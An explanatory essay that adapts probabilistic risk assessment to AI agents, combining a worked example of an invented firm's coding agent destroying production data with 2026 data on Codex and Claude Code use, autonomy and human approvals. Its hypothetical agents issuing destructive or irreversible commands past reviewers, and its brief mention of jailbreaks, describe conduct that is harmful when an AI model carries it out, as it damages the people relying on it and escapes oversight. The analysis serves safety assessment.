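# How model capability raises the frequency of AI harm through wider use and greater autonomy

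## Events, exposure and failure probabilities in risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment is a method for estimating how often a technical system will cause harm and how severe that harm will be. Engineers developed it largely for nuclear power, where the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale example, and have since used it for spacecraft and offshore drilling. Researchers are now adapting it to artificial intelligence, which requires knowing how the yearly number of harmful events changes as AI models become more capable, that is, as they complete harder tasks or complete tasks more reliably. A more capable model may fail less often on any given task and still cause more harm over a year, because people give it more work and check less of what it does. To determine whether this happens in a particular case, an analyst has to distinguish several quantities that people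 usually group together as "risk".

### Three questions and a tree

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) broke risk analysis into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. One set of answers is a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. They defined risk as the complete list of triplets, including a residual entry for scenarios nobody has thought of yet.

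The common formula for risk, probability times consequence, can give a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance the same score. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, similarly argues that an average loss is of limited use to a decision maker who cares most about the extremes. A count of harmful events per year has a related problem, because it measures how often harm occurs but not how severe it is. A risk assessment should therefore list the loss of a test database separately from the loss of a hospital's patient records, and give each its own frequency.

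Analysts often work out the second question with an event tree. The tree begins with an initiating event, the first in a sequence that leads to harm unless a safeguard stops it. A safeguard might be a person who has to approve an action, a monitor, or a restricted permission. At each safeguard the tree forks into one branch for success and one for failure, and every path ends in an outcome. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary uses a parachute jump as an example. Leaving the aircraft is the initiating event, the main and reserve parachutes are the safeguards, and only the path on which both fail ends in a casualty.

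Cross and Youngblood (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications*, put numbers on a slightly larger tree. Their initiating event happens 0.10 times per unit of time. System A should deal with it but fails with probability 0.02. Systems B and C together form the backup. On the path they calculate, B works (0.97), C fails (0.03), and the crew then steps in successfully (0.95). The frequency of that path is

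0.10 × 0.02 × 0.97 × 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0000553 per unit of time.

Only the first factor has a unit of time. The rest are conditional probabilities. For example, the 0.03 for System C is its chance of failing given that the initiating event has occurred, A has failed and B has worked. Paté-Cornell gives the multiplication rule as p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A). Because the second probability is conditional on A, analysts can multiply the two even when failures are related, as they usually are.

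### Frequency and probability

The NRC defines a frequency as the expected number of occurrences per unit of time, and warns that people wrongly use the word interchangeably with "probability", which has no unit. A frequency can be 0.01 per year or 300 per year, but the probability that something happens on a given occasion cannot exceed 1.

Confusing frequency with probability causes little error for very rare events. An accident with a frequency of 0.01 per year has very nearly a 1% probability of happening in any one year. The error is larger for software that thousands of people use every day, where the same kind of failure may happen several times a month.

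Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" and "probability" differently. They used "frequency" for any rate or fraction that repeated trials could in principle measure, and "probability" for a degree of confidence. In their usage, the share of tasks that go wrong is a frequency (in occurrences per trial), and a probability describes an analyst's uncertainty about that share. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, preferred to state both at once, as a probability curve over possible frequencies. That is good practice when inputs are uncertain, but whether a number is per year or per occasion is a separate question.

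### From tasks to harmful events

A hypothetical firm supplies coding agents, which are AI models that write and run code on their own. The agents can destroy production data, the live data a business depends on. The initiating event is an agent issuing a destructive command, before any check is applied. The firm currently runs model version A.

Exposure, written N, is the amount of use in which the event could occur. The firm has 1,000 users, and each gives the agent 200 tasks a year, so N = 200,000 tasks per year. An analyst could instead count hours of running time or individual commands, as long as the failure probability is measured per the same unit.

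The initiating-event probability, q, is the chance that a single task produces an initiating event. For version A it is 0.0001, or one task in ten thousand. Multiplying gives the initiating-event frequency, λ:

λ = N × q = 200,000 × 0.0001 = 20 destructive commands per year.

Nuclear analysts calculate λ for earthquakes in much the same way, under a standard that GlobalSpec lists. They combine the yearly frequency of earthquakes of a given size with the conditional probability that such an earthquake causes, for example, a loss of outside power.

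Each of the 20 commands is a demand, an occasion on which a safeguard has to act. The conditional failure probability, m, is the probability that the safeguards fail, given that an initiating event has occurred. It depends on how the customer has set up the work. In 80% of tasks a person supervises the agent, and there m = 0.05. Nobody supervises the other 20%, and there m = 0.5. The average is

m = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14,

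and the harm frequency, F, follows:

F = λ × m = N × q × m = 200,000 × 0.0001 × 0.14 = 2.8 losses of production data per year.

The average does not show that most of the losses come from unsupervised tasks. Supervised tasks produce 16 of the 20 destructive commands but only 0.8 losses a year. Unsupervised tasks produce 4 commands and 2.0 losses, so a fifth of the work accounts for about 70% of the harm. The average also assumes that q is the same with and without supervision. If customers left the agent alone mainly on tasks where it rarely went wrong, or mainly on tasks where it often did, the firm would have to weight m by destructive commands rather than by tasks.

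The 2.8 is the expected number of ruined databases per year, F, not a probability. If losses arrive independently and at a steady rate, the probability of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−F), or 94%. If the firm's business doubled and nothing else changed, F would double to 5.6, but the probability of at least one loss would rise only to 99.6%. A firm that tracked only the yearly probability would hardly notice that it was losing twice as many databases.

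### Where the sequence starts

In the firm's case, the analyst does not have to begin with the agent's command. Kaplan describes an initiating event as the point where things depart from the "as-planned" scenario, but a sequence of failures has several such points. He also describes trees that work backwards from an end state, and others that grow in both directions from a state in the middle. Cross and Youngblood set the boundaries according to the purpose of the analysis. The decision to be made determines which end states matter, and those end states determine which initiating events to include.

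Reactor analysts use different starting points for the same kind of accident. In one class of nuclear accident, a fault such as a failure of the feedwater system calls for a shutdown, and the control rods then fail to go in. The NRC notes that analysts treat this both as an initiating event and as an accident sequence. In the first case, the frequency of the initiating event already includes the failure of the protection system. In the second, the feedwater fault is the initiating event, and the protection system's failure is a conditional probability.

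The same move is easy to follow in the invented firm once its safeguards have names. Suppose that every destructive command meets a permission check, which fails to block it half the time. In supervised tasks a human reviewer sees the command first and misses one in ten. That reproduces the earlier figures, since 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 with a reviewer and 0.5 without. Of the 16 destructive commands in supervised tasks, 1.6 get past the reviewer; add the 4 that never had one, and 5.6 a year reach the permission check. The analyst can now start the sequence in any of four places:

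| Initiating event | λ (per year) | m | F (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent starts a task | 200,000 | 0.000014 | 2.8 |
| An agent issues a destructive command | 20 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| A destructive command reaches the permission check | 5.6 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| A destructive command runs on production data | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |

Moving the starting event later in the sequence shifts factors from m to λ without changing their product. The top and bottom rows are still poor choices. The top row begins with the start of a task, which is not a departure from plan, and its m mixes the agent's own conduct with the failure of safeguards. By the bottom row, the harm has already happened and no safeguard is left to examine. Either of the middle two rows is acceptable, but the analyst needs to say which one is in use. If the firm trained its reviewers to miss one command in twenty instead of one in ten,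 F would fall to 2.4. An analyst who starts from the agent's command would record this as a drop in m, from 0.14 to 0.12. One who starts from the permission check would record a drop in λ, from 5.6 to 4.8. Entering both drops in one calculation would count the training twice.

The table also depends on the permission check doing no worse on the commands that reviewers miss than on the rest. That could easily be false, because reviewers probably miss commands that look routine, and permission rules may let those through as well. If the check failed on 90% of the commands that reviewers missed, F would be about 3.4, even though each safeguard tested alone would look as good as before. Paté-Cornell makes the general point that failures of redundant systems should be as independent as possible, and that the analysis should include their correlation where they are not.

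The choice of initiating event for AI is still unsettled. PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* gives examples that include a hostile user "jailbreaking" a model (tricking it out of its restrictions), fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour, a mistake about important information, and a sudden jump in capabilities. A mistake happens within a task, so an analyst can count mistakes per task. A jump in capabilities, however, may change how many tasks people hand over, how many of those go wrong and how closely anyone is watching. An analyst who made it the initiating event would have to account for all of those changes in the later steps. Starting from the destructive command avoids this. The model's errors and the amount of use go into λ, every safeguard goes into m, and capability can affect either.

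The formula F = N × q × m has no term for capability. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that public attempts to estimate AI risk largely stop at measuring what models can do, and that a capability score is an input to a risk model, of little use until someone works out what it implies for the likelihood and amount of harm. For the invented firm, this means going back to the figures that produced 2.8: the 1,000 users, the 200 tasks each, the one task in ten thousand that goes wrong, the 80% of tasks under supervision, and the two failure probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5.

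The volume of use deserves as much scrutiny as the failure rates. According to Cross and Youngblood, the Reactor Safety Study traced most of the risk from light-water reactors to almost everyday deviations, not to the large pipe rupture that had preoccupied safety engineers for years. Because these small challenges came so often, the systems that dealt with them had to be very reliable. The same arithmetic applies to the firm, which would have to halve m to keep the frequency of harm constant if λ doubled. Which of these numbers change when a more capable model replaces version A, and by how much?

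## How capability brings more users and more tasks

A more capable model can change the invented firm's figure of 200,000 tasks a year simply because customers decide what to hand over, and they hand over what the agent is likely to finish. Let T be the time a finished task saves, p the chance that the agent finishes it properly, and k the cost of using the agent at all. That cost covers describing the task, checking the result and paying for the run, all converted into time. Delegating is worthwhile when

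p × T > k.

Suppose that moving an old database to a new system takes an engineer eight hours, and that describing and checking the work takes two. Delegating the job is then worthwhile only if the agent succeeds more than a quarter of the time. Customers do the job themselves if version A succeeds one time in ten, but they delegate it once the next version, B, succeeds half the time, and this kind of task starts adding to N. A modest gain in p can bring in a lot of work at once if the agent's success rate on many tasks was just below the threshold. A price cut can have the same effect by lowering k, so it is hard to tell from usage data whether capability or price caused an increase.

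Some of the extra work comes from people who had no use for version A, and some from existing customers who delegate more. Part of it will be work that nobody gave an agent before, which may go wrong at a different rate.

### Users and tasks per user

Exposure is the number of active users, U, multiplied by the tasks each gives the agent in a year, t:

N = U × t.

For version A this was 1,000 × 200. Suppose that after the switch to version B the original 1,000 users give the agent 300 tasks each, and 500 newcomers try it on 50 each. Then

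N = 1,000 × 300 + 500 × 50 = 325,000 tasks per year.

If q and m stay the same, the harm frequency rises from 2.8 to about 4.6 lost databases a year. The firm should calculate N separately for each group of users and add the results. Multiplying all 1,500 users by the 300 tasks of an established customer would give 450,000, which is far too high. The average rises only 8%, to 217 tasks per user, so an analyst who looked only at that figure might miss that every established customer now delegates 50% more tasks.

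To measure U, the firm needs to count the distinct people active within a stated period. If it counts weekly users, it also needs tasks per week, and it must multiply the product by 52 to get an annual figure. To measure t, it needs logs and a rule for where one task ends and the next begins. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied such logs for Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. (OpenAI employed or paid most of the team.) The first message in a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to contain a request for work that would take an experienced person over an hour. Later messages tended to be narrower refinements, so a firm that counted every message as a task would include many small corrections in N.

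The Codex data also show that people use agents unevenly. The average engineer on a business plan got 26.8% of their AI output from Codex and the rest from ChatGPT, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Codex produced 88.3% of the AI output of all those engineers combined. A minority of heavy users accounted for most of that output, so an estimate of t from a survey of typical users would miss much of the exposure.

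### Growth in 2026, by unit

Codex had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026 and more than 5 million by 3 June, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026). By late August the figure was 20 million, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). Some of that fourfold rise since June may come from counting users of ChatGPT Work, an agent mode for office workers, because OpenAI launched it in July and began announcing milestones for the two products together.

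Data on business adoption is more limited. Johnston and colleagues found that, as of June 2026, 17.3% of people active on OpenAI's business plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% on personal plans. These figures cover only people who already use OpenAI's products, and they don't measure how many firms have adopted agents.

New kinds of use grew fastest. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of Codex users who are not software developers rose 189-fold on organisational accounts and 137-fold on individual accounts. These multiples are large because the starting numbers were very small, and in June non-developers were still only about a fifth of Codex users by Huxiu's count. In mathematics, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the share of preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in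 April 2026 to 25% in August, though changes in how often mathematicians disclose AI use could explain part of the rise.

The fastest reported growth in use per person is inside OpenAI. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued researchers' use of coding agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A research staff does not double every month, so nearly all of this growth must come from greater use per person. But the measure is the dollar value of use, and a researcher whose use doubles in value may be running the same number of tasks, each for longer.

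Token counts have the same limitation. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May that the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites a worldwide total of around 5 billion tokens per second. A token count rises when more people use AI, but also when an agent reads longer files or takes more steps on a job it already had. Those extra steps matter if the initiating event is a destructive command, as the section on autonomy discusses, but they count toward N only if the analyst measures q per step or per token.

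Capacity is an even less direct measure of how many tasks AI performs. In November 2026 Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used chip sales and an index of how well each chip runs models to estimate that the amount of agent work the world's AI chips could do had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Raw computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same year. Capacity grew faster because newer chips have improved more at running models than their raw speed suggests, which is why Epoch AI built the index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief*.

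Using 4.6 as the growth of N would mean assuming that chips are equally busy every year and that tasks stay the same size, and neither assumption is safe. In May, Epoch AI calculated that the same set of Nvidia chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it came with 128,000, as requests in long agent jobs may. The number of agents that chips can support also depends on the model. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculated that two years of chip production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. They also ask whether there is work for all these agents, which matters for exposure because idle chips do no harm. Capacity limits how far use can grow, but tokens can grow faster than capacity for a while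 if providers use up spare capacity or serve smaller models.

User counts can also mislead in the opposite direction, by staying flat while exposure rises. Someone who moves from a chatbot to an agent still counts as one user. In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges with Codex involved an outside tool, such as a program that runs commands, compared with 21.9% of exchanges with ChatGPT. The firm's N includes only work in which the agent can reach production data.

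### Separating capability from price, product and supply

Models were improving during all this growth, but much else was changing too. Huxiu's account of Codex's rise in the first half of 2026 lists two model upgrades, a desktop app, the ability to operate a computer directly, plug-ins for particular jobs, free allowances and very expensive advertising. The user-growth chart in Johnston and colleagues' paper marks app launches and the point when Codex opened to free accounts.

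Price alone could account for much of the growth in AI use. Epoch AI calculated that $300 a day, which some Apple engineers may reportedly spend on AI, buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, a cheaper open-weight model. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that prices for a given level of performance are also falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history. That decline can make more tasks worth delegating even if the best model never improves.

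Johnston and colleagues argue that capability alone doesn't determine how much people use a model, because people with access to the same model use it to very different degrees. Use of Codex ranged from under 1% of active users on personal plans to almost everyone at OpenAI. They attribute the difference to context, such as access to the relevant files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and procedures for reviewing the results.

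OpenAI's own staff offer something closer to a controlled comparison, because they have no usage limits. In January 2026 its engineers already did more than half of their AI work through Codex, while the legal and recruiting teams hardly used it. Those teams' share rose to about 20% by early April and to 75% within another month. Price cannot explain the jump. It could have come from the training sessions OpenAI was running for staff, from an April update that extended Codex to general office work, or from a better model, GPT-5.5, released the same month.

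Model releases offer another test because their dates are known. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* reports that use of OpenAI's agents rose 2.5-fold in a week, and that weekly users passed 8 million within days, up from 5 million in early June. Even if all 3 million new users had arrived in that week, user numbers would have grown only 1.6-fold, so use per user must have risen by more than half. Slow causes, such as growing familiarity or new data centres, cannot produce such a sudden rise. But OpenAI also merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work on the same day, and reset everyone's usage limits soon afterwards, so the rise cannot be attributed to the model alone.

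The same episode shows two other influences on N, the supply of computing power and competition. Traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours, and OpenAI had to get more work out of its chips to keep up, so a shortage of computing power may have kept use below demand. Meanwhile, Anthropic extended promotional pricing for its Claude Fable 5 model and raised the weekly limits on Claude Code, its coding agent, by 50%. A rival's release can therefore increase exposure to a model that has not changed.

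Competition between Claude Code and Codex gives some support to the idea that capability attracts users. In 2025 developers generally rated Claude higher for large and complex coding projects, and in early 2026 Codex had less than a quarter of Claude Code's weekly users. Codex grew quickly after OpenAI released a model that matched Claude on a general index and beat it on coding tests. Over the four weeks to 10 August, Codex grew 20.8% and Claude Code 5.2%, by one tracking firm's figures. Huxiu says Claude Code slowed because it had already won over most of the developers who were easy to convert. A better model adds few users once most of the likely ones have signed up, and users who switch from a rival raise one company's N without raising the total.

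The evidence I would expect price and advertising to explain least well concerns the difficulty of the work.

In December 2025, 2.1% of personal users gave Codex at least one job that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. People are unlikely to keep giving an agent day-long jobs if it keeps failing, even if a discount persuaded them to try it. The figures have weaknesses. An AI classifier estimated the hours, the sample covered 0.1% of personal users, all of whom had let OpenAI train on their data, and the figures include jobs that Codex may not have finished. Johnston and colleagues attribute the increase to users' growing experience as well as better models.

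A cleaner test would give a random half of customers the new model in the same app, at the same price and with the same limits, and count tasks in both halves. Without such a test, the evidence supports only the claim that capability widens the range of work worth delegating, while price, product design and supply strongly affect how much of that work people delegate. The invented firm cannot reliably convert version B's benchmark score into a new value of N, so it should count its users and tasks before and after the switch.

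### Capable models with few outside users

A developer can also restrict access to a model so that greater capability does not lead to wider use. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model in April 2026, only to its own staff and a small group of outside customers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) therefore leaves out every path to harm that depends on external use.

That removes only part of N. Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding, research and security work, and gave it more autonomy than any earlier model. The company rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. U was small and t was large, and the tasks included work on Anthropic's own systems. Assessors of a restricted model should calculate internal and external exposure separately, and recalculate external exposure if the developer widens access.

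In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) discusses a model that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. The model, called only "Model 2", was somewhat more capable than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and the company was keeping it for internal use. Among the possible reasons for not releasing it, thezvi mentions the "relatively low adoption rate" of Claude Fable 5, which was on general sale, but gives no figure for the rate and no cause. Price may be the cause, given the promotional pricing in July, but a lack of suitable tasks would explain the low rate equally well.

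Scarce computing power could make such cases more common. If demand keeps outgrowing supply, Epoch AI expects the price of the most capable models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller, cheaper ones. The most capable model would then have fewer users than a weaker one, and a forecast that tied N to the best available benchmark score would be wrong for both models.

### Reach in company frameworks and EU law

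*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes product-safety standards as starting from a system's intended use and likely users. AI developers' safety frameworks commonly set thresholds by capability instead. For example, Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise, according to thezvi. Whether a model crosses such a threshold does not depend on how many people can use it.

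There are good reasons to base thresholds on capability. A developer can test capability before release, when the model has no users, and a single user may be enough to cause a sufficiently severe harm. But a capability threshold does not reflect changes in how many people use a model. If the number of users quadruples over a summer, the yearly number of initiating events may quadruple too, with no new test result to prompt a review. Anthropic does consider use at a later stage. Its Mythos Preview assessment describes the likelihood of harm as sensitive to both capabilities and usage patterns.

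The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a model's reach can be a factor in whether it is classified that way. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of registered end users and the model's impact on the EU market through its reach. The Act presumes that this impact is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

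Both criteria measure U but not t, so a business user who runs one task a month counts the same as one who runs thousands a day, and heavy use by a developer's own staff would barely affect either measure. Annex XIII also lists a model's autonomy and the tools it can access as part of evaluating its capabilities. A test can show how much a model is able to do on its own, but the customer who deploys it decides how much of that autonomy to use.

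## How autonomy adds actions and removes checks

Customers who come to trust an agent tend to give it longer jobs and stop approving its individual steps. In the formula F = N × q × m, a longer job raises q because the agent takes more actions, any of which could be the destructive command. Removing approvals raises m because fewer safeguards remain to stop that command. An analyst should include both effects, which do not overlap because q covers the destructive commands an agent issues and m covers the share of those commands that nothing stops.

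### More actions in each task

Let p now stand for the probability that a single action is an initiating event, and k for the number of actions in a task. The chance that all k actions are safe is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is not is

q = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent with an error rate of p = 0.0001 per action has a probability q of about 0.2% of going wrong on a job of 20 actions. Suppose a better model halves p to 0.00005, and customers respond by giving it jobs of 100 actions. Its q rises to about 0.5%, so each job is two and a half times as likely to go wrong despite the lower error rate. To keep q at 0.2% on jobs five times as long, p would have to be five times lower.

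For events this rare, q is almost exactly p × k. The two differ once errors become common, because a task with three errors counts only once in q. With p = 0.01 and 100 actions, 63% of tasks contain at least one error, but the average is one error per task. If each error can do separate damage, the analyst should use p × k, the expected number of errors.

If the analyst counts exposure in actions instead of tasks, q equals p and longer runs raise N. Multiplying the number of actions by a probability per task would count the length of the run twice.

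### When one mistake leads to another

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so that p is the same at every action regardless of what came before. Toby Ord explored a similar assumption in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success, so that 90% becomes 81%. Ord offered the model as a baseline and called the evidence for it only suggestive. Zhao (2026) recounts in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Ord had by then concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

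Zhao shows that the usual data, curves of success against task length, cannot establish whether an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that each task carries a constant risk of failure, high for some and low for others. Few of the high-risk tasks succeed at long lengths, so the successes there come mostly from low-risk tasks. The pooled risk then appears to fall with length even though the risk within each task stays constant.

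Running the same task several times helps to separate hard tasks from bad luck. Zhao did this with data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. For five frontier models in an older release of the data, the results are evidence against a constant or falling risk of failure. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained its human completion times. Both results rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data.

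Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, scored each step of agents' runs on synthetic tasks, using nine models that are mostly small or old by now. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, success declined with length roughly as it would if errors were independent. Within long runs, however, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, and agents rarely recovered after a first mistake. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at every hop. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time over eight hops but 13% of the time over sixteen, compared with the roughly 76% that independent errors would have given.

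A value of p from short runs may therefore be too low for long ones. But these studies all measure failure to finish a task, not how often agents issue destructive commands. An agent that gets stuck may stop, or it may try something drastic. The invented firm would need to count destructive commands separately for short and long runs.

### Longer runs with no reviewer

If the firm's tasks under version A take 20 actions each, its q of 0.0001 implies that p is about 0.000005 per action. Suppose that version B halves this to 0.0000025. Customers now leave 40% of tasks unsupervised instead of 20%, and they let those tasks run to 100 actions, while supervised tasks stay at 20. With N still at 200,000, so as to leave aside the growth in use, the year looks like this:

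| Tasks under version B | Number | Actions per task | Destructive commands | m | Losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 120,000 | 20 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Unsupervised | 80,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| All | 200,000 | 52 on average | 26 | 0.40 | 10.3 |

Version B issues 26 destructive commands a year, 30% more than version A's 20, and losses rise from 2.8 to 10.3. If customers had changed nothing, the better model would have cut losses to 1.4. Longer unsupervised runs alone would have brought them to 5.4, and the smaller share of supervised tasks alone to 2.3. Together, the two changes increase losses by more than the sum of their separate effects, because the extra actions fall on tasks that no longer have a reviewer.

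Here the firm does have to weight m by destructive commands. If it instead averaged m over tasks, it would get 0.23, and with the average q of 0.00013 it would estimate only 6.0 losses a year, about 40% too few.

### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how much freedom people gave the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. It draws on interactive Claude Code sessions, where Anthropic could follow a job from start to finish, and on 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers use to build their own agents. A tool call is a single use of an outside tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic could examine each API call only in isolation, and it used Claude to classify the calls because privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying data.

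Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, meaning how long Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

That near-doubling applies to very few turns. If the other 999 turns in every thousand lasted 45 seconds each, they would add up to about 12.5 hours, and the extra 20 minutes on the longest one would increase the total by less than 3%. This estimate is rough, since many turns are longer than the median and some exceed 45 minutes. Still, the increase does not show that k doubled for the average task. Turn length is also a poor measure of the number of actions, because a faster model does more in the same time, and an agent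 that splits work among several copies of itself can do more in a shorter turn.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counts actions directly, across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user prompt led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100, and a typical session had about four prompts. That suggests a k of roughly 40 if the firm treats a session as a task. Claude took about 8 actions per prompt when users made most of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when Claude made most of the decisions about what to do.

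Prompts from experts in the task also led to more actions, about 12 each compared with 5 for novices. The difference held across kinds of work and levels of task value. If a customer's staff get better at directing the agent, k may therefore rise even without a change of model. These figures cover only interactive sessions. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity, and in which nobody is at the keyboard to stop a run early.

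### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch this off. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Part of the difference could be because the heaviest users were more willing than most to skip approvals from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

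Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic infers that experienced users still supervise, but by watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, and it means that m rises by less than the loss of approvals would suggest. How much less depends on the initiating event. A user who is watching can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong module, but probably can't stop a command that deletes a database in a second, which an approval prompt could have prevented.

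A count of interruptions includes many that have nothing to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally.

Claude also stopped on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. An agent that asks before deleting anything has not yet issued a destructive command, so asking first lowers q. If the firm also recorded the user's "no" as a safeguard that worked, it would count the same pause twice, once in q and again in m.

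On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex tasks such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users may set a disproportionate share of complex tasks. Either would explain why the longest runs in the company's table have the fewest checks. The percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. However, some customers may review the results later, which Anthropic can't see.

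Only 0.8% of the API actions appeared to be irreversible ones, such as emailing a customer, but longer runs are more likely to include one. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 8% of 10-action runs and 55% of 100-action runs would contain at least one. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower both figures. Most of them do no harm, but those that do need a check beforehand, because spotting the mistake afterwards cannot undo it.

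Dropping approvals need not leave a gap if something else takes their place. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, gives a practitioner's account of how software engineers replace step-by-step approval with evidence, such as passing tests, a clean way to undo changes, or a separate AI agent that reviews the first one's work. In his view, a rewrite of a payment system with strong tests can support more autonomy than a documentation job with nothing to check it against. Osmani also describes engineers who tire of approval prompts and grant much broader access than the work needs, which removes one safeguard without adding another. (What happens to reviewers who face too many requests is a separate matter, because it can raise m even when the approvals remain in place.)

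### The autonomy models can handle and the autonomy they get

The longest turns in Claude Code lengthened smoothly, with no sharp jumps when Anthropic released new models. If capability alone determined their length, each release should have caused a jump. Anthropic suggests that users were building trust and trying more ambitious work, and that the product was improving. The smooth growth suggests that autonomy can keep rising between releases, and that the firm's q and m can rise with it. Capability may still be a cause, since people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

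Anthropic says there is a "deployment overhang" because models could handle more autonomy than people give them. As evidence, it cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a human nearly five hours, while even the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. The company warns that the figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure measures task difficulty in human working time, under test conditions with no real consequences, while the other measures elapsed time.

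Much of the gap may also reflect ordinary caution rather than unused ability, because few people would leave an agent that fails half the time alone with production data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025) reported that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed half the time. An agent that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks would therefore reach 80% only on tasks of roughly 50 to 75 minutes. If failures came at a constant rate, as in Ord's original model, the same agent would reach 99% only on tasks of about four minutes.

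Usage by Anthropic's own staff is better evidence that agents can handle more autonomy than users give them. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This would be surprising if staff had already been giving the agent as much freedom as it could handle. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of better models from that of more practised users, and an agent can succeed at a task while still taking harmful actions along the way.

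Autonomy can also fall. The longest Claude Code turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, as the number of users doubled by mid-February. Anthropic thinks that newcomers changed the mix of users, and that people returning from holiday may have swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work. Within weeks, a forecast that extended the autumn trend would have been too high.

### Removing review in stages: Utah's prescribing pilot

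Claude Code users decide for themselves when to stop approving actions. In a prescribing pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, the company and the state agreed on the steps beforehand. Nolla Health, a New York company, offers adults in the state an app that scans the face, asks questions and chooses a treatment for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the stages:

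- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
- For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving an escalation or a side effect.

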